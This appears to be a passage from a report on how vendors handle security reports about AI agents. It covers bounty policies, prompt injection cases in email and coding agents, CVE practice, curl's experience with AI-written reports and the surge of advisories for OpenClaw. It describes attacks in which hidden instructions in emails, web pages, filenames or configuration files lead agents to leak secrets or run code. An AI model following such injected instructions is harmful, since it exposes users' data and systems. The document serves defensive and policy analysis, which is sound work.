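| Silent | 115 | A reporting channel, but no guidance on AI | Cursor, Samsung |
| Restrictive, no channel | 96 | Nowhere to send the report | Otter |
| Restrictive, refusal | 7 | An explicit exclusion of AI flaws | Tripadvisor |

A vendor whose policy does not mention AI may still fix flaws in its AI agents. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had such a policy and had already fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code. A vendor may reasonably treat data theft the same way whatever the method, and see no need for special rules. But the finder has to write the report without knowing whether the vendor will accept it. In the earlier formula, an unclear policy lowers the finder's estimate of *p*, the chance that the vendor confirms the report, even if the flaw certainly exists.

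Most vendors that paid for reports of AI flaws used their ordinary rates. Of 33 programmes with public rewards for such flaws, 20 had a single price list for AI and conventional reports. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. Of the policies that mentioned AI, 65% promised a response time, compared with 31% of the rest. This may only be because companies with experienced security teams write fuller policies.

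Most of these rules were new. The earliest change the researchers found was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Seven companies updated their rules on AI in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. The sample over-represents established companies because Gartner's lists serve corporate buyers, so it provides little evidence about tool servers that individual volunteers publish on GitHub.

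### Google's programme and the feedback button

Google revised its rules shortly after the period that Piao and colleagues covered. It announced an AI Vulnerability Reward Program on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). By then it had paid finders more than $430,000 for AI-related issues. Some of these issues had fallen under a separate programme for abuse, meaning harmful uses of a product that need not involve a coding error. The new programme put abuse and security issues under one set of rules and reward tables, so finders no longer had to guess which programme would take their report. Google runs a different programme for its open-source code and changed that programme's rewards in 2026.

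Kotsovinos and Flynn instead direct users to report problems with a model's content, such as offensive text, through the feedback function inside each product. That function records the model's version and the context of the conversation, which Google's safety teams need to work out what happened. The remedy also differs, as it is usually further training for the whole model and can take a long time.

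This is a sensible way to diagnose a bad answer. A security team can do little with a screenshot if it doesn't know the model version, and paying a bounty for every offensive sentence would encourage people to keep producing them. When Piao and colleagues collected OpenAI's policy, the company excluded such problems from its bounty for a similar reason. It argued that they are not separate flaws that someone can fix directly.

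But a feedback button gives the finder no bounty, points or public credit, so someone who needs two days to show that a model systematically gives dangerous advice has little reason to do the work. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents linked to vendors in their sample, while only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incident figure relies heavily on press coverage, which probably includes offensive answers more often than quiet data theft. Even so, vendors pay outsiders to look for security flaws but leave the discovery of harmful answers largely to chance.

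The boundary between content problems and security flaws is harder to draw for agents than for chatbots, because an agent turns its output into actions. One of the active supporters in the study accepted a report only if the model's output changed a victim's account or data. Under that rule, a rude draft reply is a content problem, but an agent has a reportable security flaw if it follows instructions in an incoming email and sends a confidential attachment with its reply.

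### What vendors did with the reports they received

Vendors may not acknowledge a flaw in an email agent, which reads and sends a user's mail, even when researchers demonstrate a working attack. One research team hijacked all 63 email agent applications it tested, using emails that presented the attacker's request as a necessary repair to the mailbox. The first success took fewer than two attempts on average. The team told the vendors, and 22 of them formally acknowledged the risk, or about 35% if each application had its own vendor. Acknowledging the risk does not mean that a vendor has fixed it. The flaws received 16 CVE identifiers.

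Part of the difficulty is deciding who should act. In earlier tests, the same team hijacked all 1,404 tested combinations of application, mail service and language model. The more resistant models took more attempts, but no more than three on average. A vendor could therefore reduce the risk by choosing a more resistant model, but could not remove it. The team asked framework developers to check whether each action matches the user's request, model vendors to train their models against deception, and application developers to grant fewer permissions. Each group can fairly say that the other two should act. Piao and colleagues recommend that application vendors either forward such reports to the model's provider or tell finders which model they use.

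The fullest public account of vendors' responses comes from Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher. In August 2025 he published a series on flaws in agent software, mostly coding assistants, on his blog Embrace The Red. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Rehberger had told vendors about the flaws before publishing, and many vendors had fixed them. According to the blog's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), he also wanted to push unresponsive vendors to act by drawing attention to them.

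The table gives six cases. The dates for Cursor come from Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, those for Devin from its *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, and the others from Rehberger's December 2025 talk, *Agentic ProbLLMs*.

| Product (vendor) | Reported | Response | Fix | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 26 May 2025 | Rated high severity | 6 June 2025 | CVE-2025-55284 |
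| Cursor (Cursor) | 30 June 2025 | Resolved on 7 July | Released on 29 July 2025 | CVE-2025-54132 |
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | 5 July 2025 | Advisory on 7 October | 17 July 2025 | None |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | Date not given | Credited to several finders | 12 August 2025 | CVE-2025-53773 |
| Devin (Cognition) | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no answers | None announced after 120 days | None |
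| Gemini models (Google) | February 2024 | Not addressed in the models | None by December 2025 | None |

Anthropic, Cursor and AWS each had a fix ready within two weeks, inside the usual 90-day deadline, though Cursor's users had to wait another 22 days for the release that contained it. These vendors have paid staff, and the flaws could be fixed with narrow changes. Claude Code, for example, asked for the user's approval before running most commands, but the exceptions included some commands that could send data out. Anthropic could fix this without changing the assistant's purpose.

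In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, reviewed the first 15 posts of the series. He found an "alarming number" of flaws that vendors had left unfixed after 90 or 120 days. He thought that fixing most of them would make the tools much less useful, and he called some of the systems insecure as designed.

Devin fits this explanation only partly. It is a hosted coding agent with a terminal, a browser and, by default, unrestricted internet access. Rehberger showed that hidden instructions could make it send out passwords and keys through the terminal or the browser, and restricting those tools would limit the work it could do. But Devin also leaked data by loading images from untrusted websites. Cursor had dealt with a flaw of that type in a week, so the need to keep Devin useful does not explain Cognition's delay in dealing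 with this one. It also does not explain why Cognition stopped answering questions about its plans.

Other finders had similar experiences with smaller vendors. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), the security company told Windsurf, which makes a coding assistant, on 1 August 2025 about a flaw that could leak data. HiddenLayer followed up after two weeks, still had no response in mid-September and published on 17 October, 77 days after the first message. In its test, the leak worked even with automatic execution switched off, so cautious users were exposed too.

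On the same day, INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, listed a Windsurf flaw that allowed attackers to read and write files outside the user's project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-62353* (2025) lists all versions as affected, so users who read the notice had no safe version to install. They could stop using the program or keep it away from untrusted files, much like the users with a work-around in the 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu.

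*Another Day, Another Leak*, by the security firm VerSprite, describes writing to the vendor of CodeGPT, an assistant that runs inside a code editor, about a flaw and receiving no acknowledgement. When the vendor released a new version in late August 2025, VerSprite tested it in case the vendor had silently fixed the flaw, but the attack still worked. The firm noted that vendors of comparable products had fixed related flaws promptly.

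All these accounts come from finders, some of whom sell security services, and the vendors may remember events differently. A report can also go to an inbox nobody reads. Cognition agreed to buy Windsurf in July 2025, so two of the least responsive names above belonged to one company during a takeover. These cases show that vendors sometimes don't respond, but not how often.

A vendor's failure to answer a report matters more if several people find the same flaw. Rehberger credits Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk with also reporting the Copilot flaw to Microsoft. Willison notes that Elad Beber had independently reported one of the flaws in an Anthropic tool server. People who use similar methods on the same popular products will often find the same flaws, and attackers can use those methods too. An unanswered report may therefore describe a flaw that several other people already know about.

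### A flaw or intended behaviour

Some vendors answer reports but say that the software works as intended. Rehberger reported that a web page could get Anthropic's computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen and mouse, to download and run a malicious program. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative" because it had already warned of such risks in its documentation. On HackerOne, that status brings the reporter neither points nor a penalty.

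Developers who read the warning knew the risk and could run the agent on an isolated machine. Maintainers of ordinary software do much the same with a threat model. The approach works less well when a developer builds a product on the agent and sells it to people who have never seen the documentation, because those customers bear a risk that the developer accepted.

A vendor can also respond to a reported flaw by pointing to a trust prompt that the user has already answered. *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes how a file's name alone could carry instructions to the assistant. Windsurf replied that an existing feature partly mitigated the problem. When a user opens a folder, the editor asks whether they trust the people who wrote its files. This helps users who answer no, but a programmer may well open unfamiliar code so that the assistant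 can examine it, and answering yes doesn't show which later actions they would have approved.

Vendors can treat even ordinary flaws as out of scope. OX Security, which sells software security tools, found that Cursor and Windsurf contained an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser engine both editors rely on. It counted at least 94 known vulnerabilities in that version and demonstrated an attack using one. Cursor called the report "out of scope" and Windsurf did not respond. Vendors often exclude outdated components because automated scanners produce long lists of them, most of which nobody can exploit in practice. A working demonstration removes much of that objection. Chromium's developers had already written the fix, but only the editors' vendors could deliver it to their users.

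Responsibility is harder to assign when every part of an attack works correctly. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported on more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools. The attacks combined prompt injection, actions the agent could take without asking, and legitimate features of the underlying code editor. These features were reasonably safe when only a person could trigger them, but some could leak data or run commands once an agent could trigger them on a stranger's instructions. The editor's makers can say that the feature is intended, and the model's makers can say that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection. That leaves the vendor who combined the model with the editor and is probably best placed to add a check between them.

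A dispute of this kind arose in 2026 over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Programs that use the protocol list their tool servers in a configuration file. Anthropic's software library for MCP starts the listed servers, some of which run on the user's machine. According to PolicyLayer's *Windsurf Zero-Click Prompt Injection to RCE (CVE-2026-30615)*, OX Security published an advisory on 15 April 2026 that traced four families of attack to this design. In the Windsurf case, malicious content added the attacker's server to the configuration file, and the library then started it. The user did not have to click on anything.

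The case for calling this intended is that users need some way to specify which programs should start, and a library that starts them is working correctly. Many threat models also exclude attackers who can already edit files on the user's computer. If the library refused to start local programs, many legitimate tool servers would stop working.

That reasoning assumes that only the user, or someone who has already broken in, can edit the file. But a coding agent can edit files too, and anyone whose text the agent reads may be able to steer it. The assumption therefore no longer holds, although the library's code may not have changed. The critics want a safeguard in the library, such as asking the user before it starts a server for the first time, because one change there would protect every product that adopts it.

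The decision also determines how much work finders and product vendors have to do. If the library is at fault, one report and one CVE may be enough. Otherwise, finders have to report the problem to every product that lets an agent edit its own configuration, and each vendor has to triage it and write its own fix. The Windsurf flaw received its own CVE, which helps Windsurf's users but does not warn users of other products with the same weakness.

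### Fixed, paid for and not announced

A vendor can also accept a report, pay for it and fix the flaw without telling the public. Guan, a security researcher, reported prompt injection flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Projects can use these agents in their automated workflows, where outsiders could attack the agents through text such as comments on a project's page. According to Guan's disclosure timeline, Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100, Google paid $1,337 and GitHub paid $500. All three vendors fixed the flaws, but when the case became public in spring 2026, none had published a security advisory on GitHub or obtained a CVE.

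These rewards are small for the severity involved. At the $40 an hour in the earlier example, $100 pays for two and a half hours of work. A finder could accept that if the report also led to a CVE and an official credit, which count towards *R*, the value of reputation. Without them, the finder's best remaining reward is the attention from an article or a talk. A vendor who avoids a public record may encourage finders to publish when and how they choose.

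The strongest argument for not disclosing a flaw applies to hosted products, where a fix reaches every customer at once. A notice could worry customers who don't need to act, and it might help attackers find similar weaknesses elsewhere. Also, if every wording of a successful prompt injection received a CVE, the database would fill with entries that nobody could ever mark as fixed.

A vendor can still disclose a flaw in a hosted service that it fixes itself, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an attacker could email a company and make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to the company's documents, leak internal data without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers did not need to do anything, but it still published CVE-2025-32711 in June 2025. A year earlier, it had announced that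 it would issue CVEs for critical flaws in its cloud services even in such cases.

Customers can use a notice of this kind to check whether a flaw affected them before it was repaired. Suppose a law firm's AI assistant could leak documents from March until the vendor repaired it in May. The repair protects the firm afterwards, but the firm still needs to know whether a client's contract leaked in April, and it may have a legal duty to tell that client. Without the dates and a description of the flaw, the firm has no reason to search its records, which it may delete after a few months.

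EchoLeak could have caused significant harm, and customers needed to assess their own risk, so it met both conditions under which the CVE Program's rules recommend disclosing a flaw in a hosted service. Many other flaws that expose customers' data to outsiders would meet them too. The rules recommend that vendors disclose these flaws but don't require it.

The vendors' argument about hosted fixes does not apply to software that customers run themselves. A project that adds an agent to its automated workflow can often pin the agent to one version, and many projects do so to avoid unexpected changes. If that version has a flaw, the project keeps it until somebody updates the agent. Dependabot cannot warn about a flaw that has no advisory, and without a warning, a security team with a hundred updates waiting has no reason to install this one first.

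AWS fixed a flaw in Amazon Q Developer, which runs in the programmer's editor, and published an advisory 82 days later without a CVE. Rehberger had described the flaw publicly in August, so attackers could read about it more than five weeks before the advisory appeared. Most users may have received the new version automatically. A company that controls its own updates could learn of the flaw by reading the advisory, but a tool that searches for CVE numbers would have missed it.

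The rules give somewhat more support to the argument that a risk comes with the feature. Authorities may not reject a request merely because it concerns AI, but they may conclude that a program behaved as designed and therefore has no vulnerability. This makes some sense for the model's general tendency to follow instructions it reads, which no release will remove. It is less convincing for the specific routes attackers use to exploit that tendency, such as an image that loads without permission or a command that runs without approval, because vendors have repeatedly closed such routes.

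A vulnerability record can focus on the part of a problem that somebody can fix, as in the Cursor case. MITRE's *Cursor's Mermaid Diagram Tool is Vulnerable to an Arbitrary Image Fetch* (2025), the official CVE record, describes a diagram-drawing function that could load images from any address. It classifies the flaw as a known type of coding weakness and does not address the model's susceptibility to manipulation. GitHub assigned the identifier and published the record on 1 August 2025, three days after the fix was released.

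The severity score describes the flaw less well. The record gives it 4.4 out of 10, partly because the attack is rated as complex and as requiring high privileges. Embrace The Red places it among high-severity attacks that work remotely and without a click. The score depends partly on what access the attacker needs beforehand. In a prompt injection, the attacker may need none, because the agent already has the user's access and uses it on the attacker's behalf. Companies that patch the highest-scoring flaws first could leave such a flaw unpatched for months.

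The vendor often has the first right to assign a CVE, so a company that might prefer silence decides whether its own flaw should get one. A finder can challenge a refusal, but the 72-hour limit for a reply applies only once the flaw is public. This gives finders another reason to publish, even if the vendor has already paid them and fixed the problem. OpenClaw's maintainers, by contrast, published hundreds of advisories for a single agent project in 2026.

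## 2024 to early 2026: invalid machine-written reports and the end of curl's bounty

curl is a program and code library that transfers data over the internet, and it is not agent software. But its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, publishes unusually full records of the security reports it receives. They cover the years in which the project paid for reports, received a flood of invalid ones and stopped paying.

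The curl security team had seven experienced maintainers, and on average one of them answered a new report within an hour (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). A small agent project would have fewer people to deal with as many invalid reports.

### What the bounty paid for

This history of the bounty comes from *Tag Archives*, a page of Stenberg's blog, daniel.haxx.se. The programme opened on HackerOne in April 2019. curl first paid rewards out of donations and kept them low, paying $1,400 in total for the six vulnerabilities it confirmed in the first year. The Internet Bug Bounty, a fund for flaws in open-source software that paused in 2026, later took over the payments. By October 2024, a finder could expect roughly $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one. Over the life of the programme, finders reported 87 confirmed vulnerabilities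 and earned more than $100,000.

| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to April 2020 | 112 | 5% |
| April 2020 to October 2024 | 365 | 18% |
| 2024 | 86 | About 15% |
| 2025 | 181 | Below 5% |

The second row is the difference between two totals on the blog, so it overlaps with the third row. The yearly totals come from Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 2, 2026*, one of his weekly letters.

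The bounty's first year was as bad as 2025 by this measure, long before chatbots could write a report. The team quickly dismissed about 80% of that year's reports because they concerned things the bounty did not cover. Many, for example, complained that anyone could edit curl's wiki. The share of valid reports then more than tripled while the rewards rose, so higher rewards evidently did not ruin the programme in those years.

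### Reports that took longer to reject

Stenberg places the start of the decline in the second half of 2024 and says it accelerated badly in 2025. In October 2024 he wrote that the worst reports took the team only a few minutes each. He worried more about long, well-presented reports that turned out to be wrong, because the team had to analyse them properly before rejecting them.

Language models made that kind of report easy to produce. In a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg examined one. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist, and the debugger session, the crash and the memory contents were made up. A maintainer who receives such a report has to look for the function and try the attack before ruling out a vulnerability.

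The problem grew quickly. In spring 2025, Stenberg wrote in *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in* that the team had marked only 11 of 520 reports as "AI slop", meaning obvious machine-written junk, and that the queue was empty. By early July, about 20% of that year's reports were slop and only about 5% had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities.

Obvious slop does not explain the whole decline. Without it, five in every 80 reports, or about 6%, would have been valid, still far below the earlier level. Stenberg suspected that chatbots had also misled many of the other finders but had left fewer traces in their reports. The published figures don't show how many of those reports were ordinary human mistakes.

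By September the team was receiving three or four reports a week. In December it received six, twelve and nine reports on HackerOne in the weeks covered by Stenberg's letters *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025* and *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. The team confirmed two of the 27. One report was 736 lines long, and Stenberg thought 20 would have been enough.

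Some people used AI-powered tools to find real vulnerabilities. The first of those letters mentions three found this way that were awaiting publication. AI assistance alone was therefore a poor reason to reject a report, even when invalid AI-written reports were most common.

### The hours behind each valid report

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, estimates that triaging one report takes two to eight hours. Stenberg said in July 2025 that each report occupied three or four members of the team for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total.

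If 15% of reports are valid, the OpenSSF estimate implies 13 to 53 hours of triage for each valid report. If 5% are valid, it implies 40 to 160 hours, so confirming a single flaw could take up to a month of full-time work before anyone began to repair it.

If an hour is worth $40, as in the earlier example, even the low end of that range comes to $1,600, which is more than the $1,220 average bounty curl had paid up to October 2024. The Internet Bug Bounty covered the reward, but curl's team had to put in the hours, much as maintainers on huntr did.

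By the same estimate, triage took 170 to 690 hours in 2024 and 360 to 1,450 hours in 2025. While triage time rose, the number of valid reports fell from about 13 in 2024 to at most nine in 2025.

Such an average hides large differences between reports. The team could reject a complaint about the wiki in minutes, while an invented memory error with a convincing test program might take several people days to investigate. Stenberg works on curl full time, but he wrote that some colleagues might have only three hours a week for it. One plausible false report could use up all of that time, and the team received eight reports in one week of July 2025.

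### January and February 2026

According to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*, curl received seven reports within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team found no vulnerability among them. curl received 20 reports in the first 16 days of 2026, well over double the 2025 rate.

On 14 January, Stenberg proposed removing the bounty from curl's documentation. He explained the decision on 26 January in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), and the rewards ended on 31 January. From 1 February, the project asked finders to use GitHub's private reporting form instead of HackerOne. Stenberg wanted to leave HackerOne partly so that everyone would notice that something had changed.

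He had considered charging a fee for each report but decided against it. Collecting small sums from many countries would create more work, including refunds and complaints, and a fee would keep out some people with real findings. HackerOne's reputation points had not helped enough, because a newcomer who lost points could open another account.

The team kept one penalty, banning people who sent slop and ridiculing them in public. One of them told Stenberg that he had ruined their professional life, although Stenberg knew them only by an alias. He still considers exposure one of the better ways to get the message across, but he concedes that the person might be a teenager who made a single mistake. Like points, ridicule affects only people who care about the name they used, and it may also frighten away honest beginners.

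The move to GitHub lasted less than a month. daniel.haxx.se's *curl security moves again* (2026) lists 15 complaints about GitHub's form, several of them serious for a security team:

- GitHub emailed the full text of every report to the team, which could not turn this off, so details of unfixed flaws travelled through ordinary email.
- The team could not publish the reports it rejected, which Stenberg regards as essential for an open project.
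- Team members could not discuss a report among themselves without the finder reading along.
- They could not label reports as slop for later statistics, or block an abusive finder directly from the report.
- curl is a CVE Numbering Authority, but the form did not let the team enter its own identifiers.

Most of these gaps concern invalid reports. GitHub designed the form for reports that become published advisories, but more than 95% of curl's reports in 2025 did not. Open-source agent projects that rely on the form will have the same problems if they attract many invalid reports.

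Email would have been no better, because the team loses track of parallel cases in it and cannot easily publish whole conversations. On 25 February Stenberg announced the return to HackerOne, still without rewards. The platform became the official channel again on 1 March.

### Before and after the rewards

The end of the bounty looks like a natural experiment. The table compares the months around it, with reports converted to weekly rates.

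| Period | Rewards | Channel | Reports per week | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Yes | HackerOne | 3.5 | Below 5% |
| 1 to 16 January 2026 | Yes | HackerOne | 9 | None of the seven in the 16-hour burst |
| February 2026 | No | GitHub | 2 | One of eight |
| April 2026 | No | HackerOne | 7 | 15 to 16% |

Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026* that reports had become fewer, but that the change of platform might be the cause and that slop had already turned up in the GitHub inbox. He did not conclude that removing the money had worked, although January and February alone would suggest it.

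His caution was justified: in *[Daniel's week] February 27, 2026* he described new reports arriving as soon as HackerOne reopened, as though people had been waiting for it. curl was offering no money by then, so February was probably quiet in large part because the inbox was unfamiliar. Some of those finders may not have heard that the rewards were gone, though, and eight reports are too few to estimate what share were valid.

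By April the weekly rate of reports was double that of 2025 and not far below that of early January, but the reports were much better. According to *High-Quality Chaos* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026), slop was no longer a problem, and the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had returned to the 2024 level or slightly above it. Stenberg later dated the change to "maybe" some point in March in *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se, 2026).

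The finders were using better tools. When a reader asked what curl had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Willison (2026) quotes Linux kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman as saying in early April that AI-made reports had become real about a month earlier, in all open-source projects. People from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Django, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend. His poll was informal and its respondents were self-selected, but bounty removals are unlikely to explain a trend shared by so many projects at the same time.

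We cannot use curl's figures to separate the effect of ending rewards from that of other changes, because the project stopped paying on 1 February, changed platforms twice within a month, and then received reports from people with much better models. Ending the rewards may have driven away some people who sent guesses for a quick profit, and the share of valid reports in April might otherwise have been lower. It may equally have made no difference. A similar project that kept paying and changed nothing would provide a fairer comparison. Node.js would have been a candidate, but it introduced a minimum Signal score during the same winter.

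curl was also changing in other ways. By May 2026, AI tools that the project used or invited had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, according to daniel.haxx.se's *Category Archives*. Those fixes removed many of the easier flaws that outside finders might have reported. By November the team had raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability too, so later shares of valid reports are not strictly comparable with those of 2024.

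### Correct reports, and too many of them

With 15% of reports valid, each confirmed flaw took 13 to 53 hours of triage on the OpenSSF estimate, the same as in 2024. But curl now received many more reports, and seven a week require 14 to 56 hours of triage, compared with 3 to 13 hours a week in 2024. The estimate may be too low for this period. In his October 2026 talk, Stenberg said that assessing one report takes hours to days and that better reports take longer, while the repair is usually quick.

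In May the rate passed one report a day. On one Thursday, a public holiday in Sweden, curl received 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as it had received in two months two years earlier, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] May 18, 2026*. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on security reports, and his wife had for the first time said she was concerned about his hours.

The team then took all of July off from vulnerability reports. The CVE Program had warned the team that an authority that assigns CVE identifiers must respond within 72 hours in some critical cases. Stenberg answered that the body above curl in the programme could assign an identifier in an emergency, and no such case arose. *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers felt relieved within days and went back to writing features. Companies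 with support contracts still received help during the pause, but no new company bought a contract. Stenberg did not yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, though he thought it unlikely.

It gave the team a rest but did not reduce the flow of reports for long. In *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, Stenberg counted about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. By the OpenSSF estimate, that is 20 to 80 hours of triage a day. Two days later, curl began to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public so more people could share the work.

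Nearly all the obvious junk reports had stopped by then. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had received hundreds of reports in the previous few months, all made with some use of AI. He no longer calls them slop, because they are typically accurate, though much too long. They also often include a working demonstration, which used to be one of the hardest parts of a report to produce.

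Many of these accurate reports still do not describe vulnerabilities. About 19% of curl's reports up to October 2024 concerned ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% in 2026. Including vulnerabilities, roughly six in ten reports in 2026 identified something worth fixing, up from one in three. Counting only the vulnerabilities therefore understates what curl gains from triage. But when a finder labels a bug as a vulnerability, it takes priority over everything else, and a maintainer has to show why it shouldn't.

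A scan in November is an extreme example. The curl project had enrolled in OSS Scanner, a service in which Anthropic examines important open-source code with AI. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) describes an automated email that reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five of them, all of low severity, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have introduced the flaw it described. Two weeks after the email, the team had not dealt with 11 of the reported bugs.

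### Whether the money was to blame

curl's new policy gave a blunt reason for ending the bounty. As TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* reports, the policy blames the rewards for tempting people to invent flaws and so overloading the team. This fits the reward model, in which guesses pay off once reports cost almost nothing to write.

But HackerOne's comparison, which Stenberg published alongside his decision, only partly fits that explanation. Over the previous four quarters, reports to curl had risen sharply, while reports to other open-source programmes that also paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, had stayed mostly flat or declined slightly. Money alone cannot explain this difference, since all of these projects offered it. Stenberg suspected that money was a big part of the cause, but did not explain why curl suffered more than the others.

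Fame may be one reason, because curl runs on billions of devices and a CVE in it looks impressive on a job application. Ending the bounty did not remove that reward. On 10 February, ten days after the payments stopped, a finder appealed to MITRE because curl had fixed the bug they reported but refused to assign it a CVE. The attack needed a web address with an illegal leading dot, which an ordinary name lookup cannot resolve. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and agreed with the project on 24 June. The finder may have hoped for a bounty when they sent the report in December, but they pursued the CVE for months after curl had stopped paying.

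Bounty platforms and professional bug hunters reply that the money also drew skilled finders, and that better filtering was the right way to deal with everyone else. Stenberg agrees that bounties attracted skilled people. He told The Stack that they had been good for open source, and his records support him. Up to October 2024, curl paid 69 bounties to 27 people. Five of them earned 44 of the bounties, and one of those five, Harry Sintonen, earned 25. Someone who returns that often has learned the code and the protocols behind it, and a project could reasonably fear losing that person if it ended its bounty.

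Curl continued to receive many valid reports after it stopped paying for them. Under the bounty, it had confirmed about one vulnerability a month, and the release of 14 October 2026 alone fixed 22. The bounty had served a purpose when it began, because finding a flaw in curl took days of skilled work and the reward compensated people for that time. By 2026 a finder with a good model needed much less time, so public credit or an employer's interest could be enough motivation. The most serious of the 22 flaws was reported by Luna Tong at Anthropic, which does not depend on curl's rewards to run its scanner.

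Stricter filtering could have helped curl more in 2025, but it would also have blocked valid reports. Had curl accepted reports only from its five most successful finders, it would have avoided nearly all the invalid ones and still received reports of about 64% of the flaws it had paid for up to October 2024. It would have missed the other 25 flaws, which 22 different people had found. It would also have turned away most newcomers, and Stenberg notes that most reports to a project like curl come from people it has never heard from before. A lower threshold would have blocked fewer valid reports but let in more guesses, and he found HackerOne's available settings insufficient.

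By the end of 2026, filtering out every false report would have saved curl's maintainers little work. Only four of the 45 findings that Anthropic's scanner sent in November were false.

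## January to September 2026: hundreds of advisories for one agent project

OpenClaw began in November 2025 as a weekend project by Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer. It connects a language model to the user's files, command line and browser, and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. According to *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), it took its present name on 29 January 2026 and gained 60,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, within four days. By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project on the site. Steinberger had been the only maintainer until January, and the project had no security response team when it became popular.

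As OpenClaw gained users, people began finding vulnerabilities in it. In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University counted 470 security advisories by 15 April, which came in three waves. The table adds a count for 30 April from OpenClaw's post *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* and one for 15 May from *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026).

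| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | 73 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | 223 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 | 470 |
| 16 to 30 April | 65 | 4.3 | 535 |
| 1 to 15 May | 67 | 4.5 | 602 |

In late February, new advisories appeared while the maintainers were still merging patches for the first 73. Many finders had worked separately on those 73, although Suwansathit and colleagues call them a coordinated audit. Fort reports in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* that AISLE, a company whose AI system searches code for flaws, found 15. The next finder had nine, and people outside the top six shared 31 credits.

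By 23 September, GitHub's staff had reviewed 629 OpenClaw advisories, as Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) report in *Agents on the Patch Path*. TensorFlow, a much older machine-learning library, had the second-highest count, at 421. Subtracting the mid-May figure of 602 from 629 doesn't give the number of advisories OpenClaw published after that, because the two figures are counts of different things.

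### Why the counts disagree

The 602 are repository advisories, and the 629 are reviewed advisories. A flaw may have both kinds and a CVE, or only a repository advisory, so totals vary widely depending on where people look. Li and colleagues cite public trackers that listed a little over 100 advisories and a little over ten CVEs by April, when OpenClaw's own page had more than 400 notices.

Many OpenClaw advisories had no CVE at first. In late February the security company VulnCheck listed 170 of them, about three quarters of all the advisories OpenClaw had published by the end of the month. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) describes how VulnCheck tried to claim all 170 at once so that it could evaluate them and assign CVEs. The company had asked two OpenClaw maintainers beforehand. One replied that GitHub's advisories were "fine at this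 stage, thanks," and the other did not answer.

MITRE objected that a claim has to concern a particular vulnerability, not a supplier with many vulnerabilities. VulnCheck accepted that a bulk request was the wrong format, but it could still assign CVEs one by one and had begun to publish them by 5 March.

The missing CVE identifiers mattered more to companies than to the project. Most corporate vulnerability scanners, patch management systems and compliance rules rely on CVEs. A company that depended on these systems could run an old version of OpenClaw and see no warning about a flaw that the maintainers had publicly described weeks earlier. Dependabot can warn about flaws that have no CVE, but it checks software projects, and someone who has only installed OpenClaw on a laptop may not have one.

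Security specialists disagreed about the remedy. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought it silly to turn VulnCheck away when it was offering to do the work, since many organisations ignore anything without a CVE. Alexandre Dulaunoy, who leads security research at CIRCL, a computer emergency response centre, asked why anyone needed a CVE when a documented public advisory already existed. Dulaunoy's position suits teams that can combine several databases, but companies that can't still need someone to assign a CVE.

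More identifiers also led to double counting. On 5 March, VulnCheck published two CVE records, ten seconds apart, for the same weakness. It could let an attacker work out a secret token by measuring how long the program took to reject each guess. Both records link to the same patch, but *CVE-2026-28464* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.12 as affected, while *CVE-2026-28475* (2026) lists versions before 2026.2.13.

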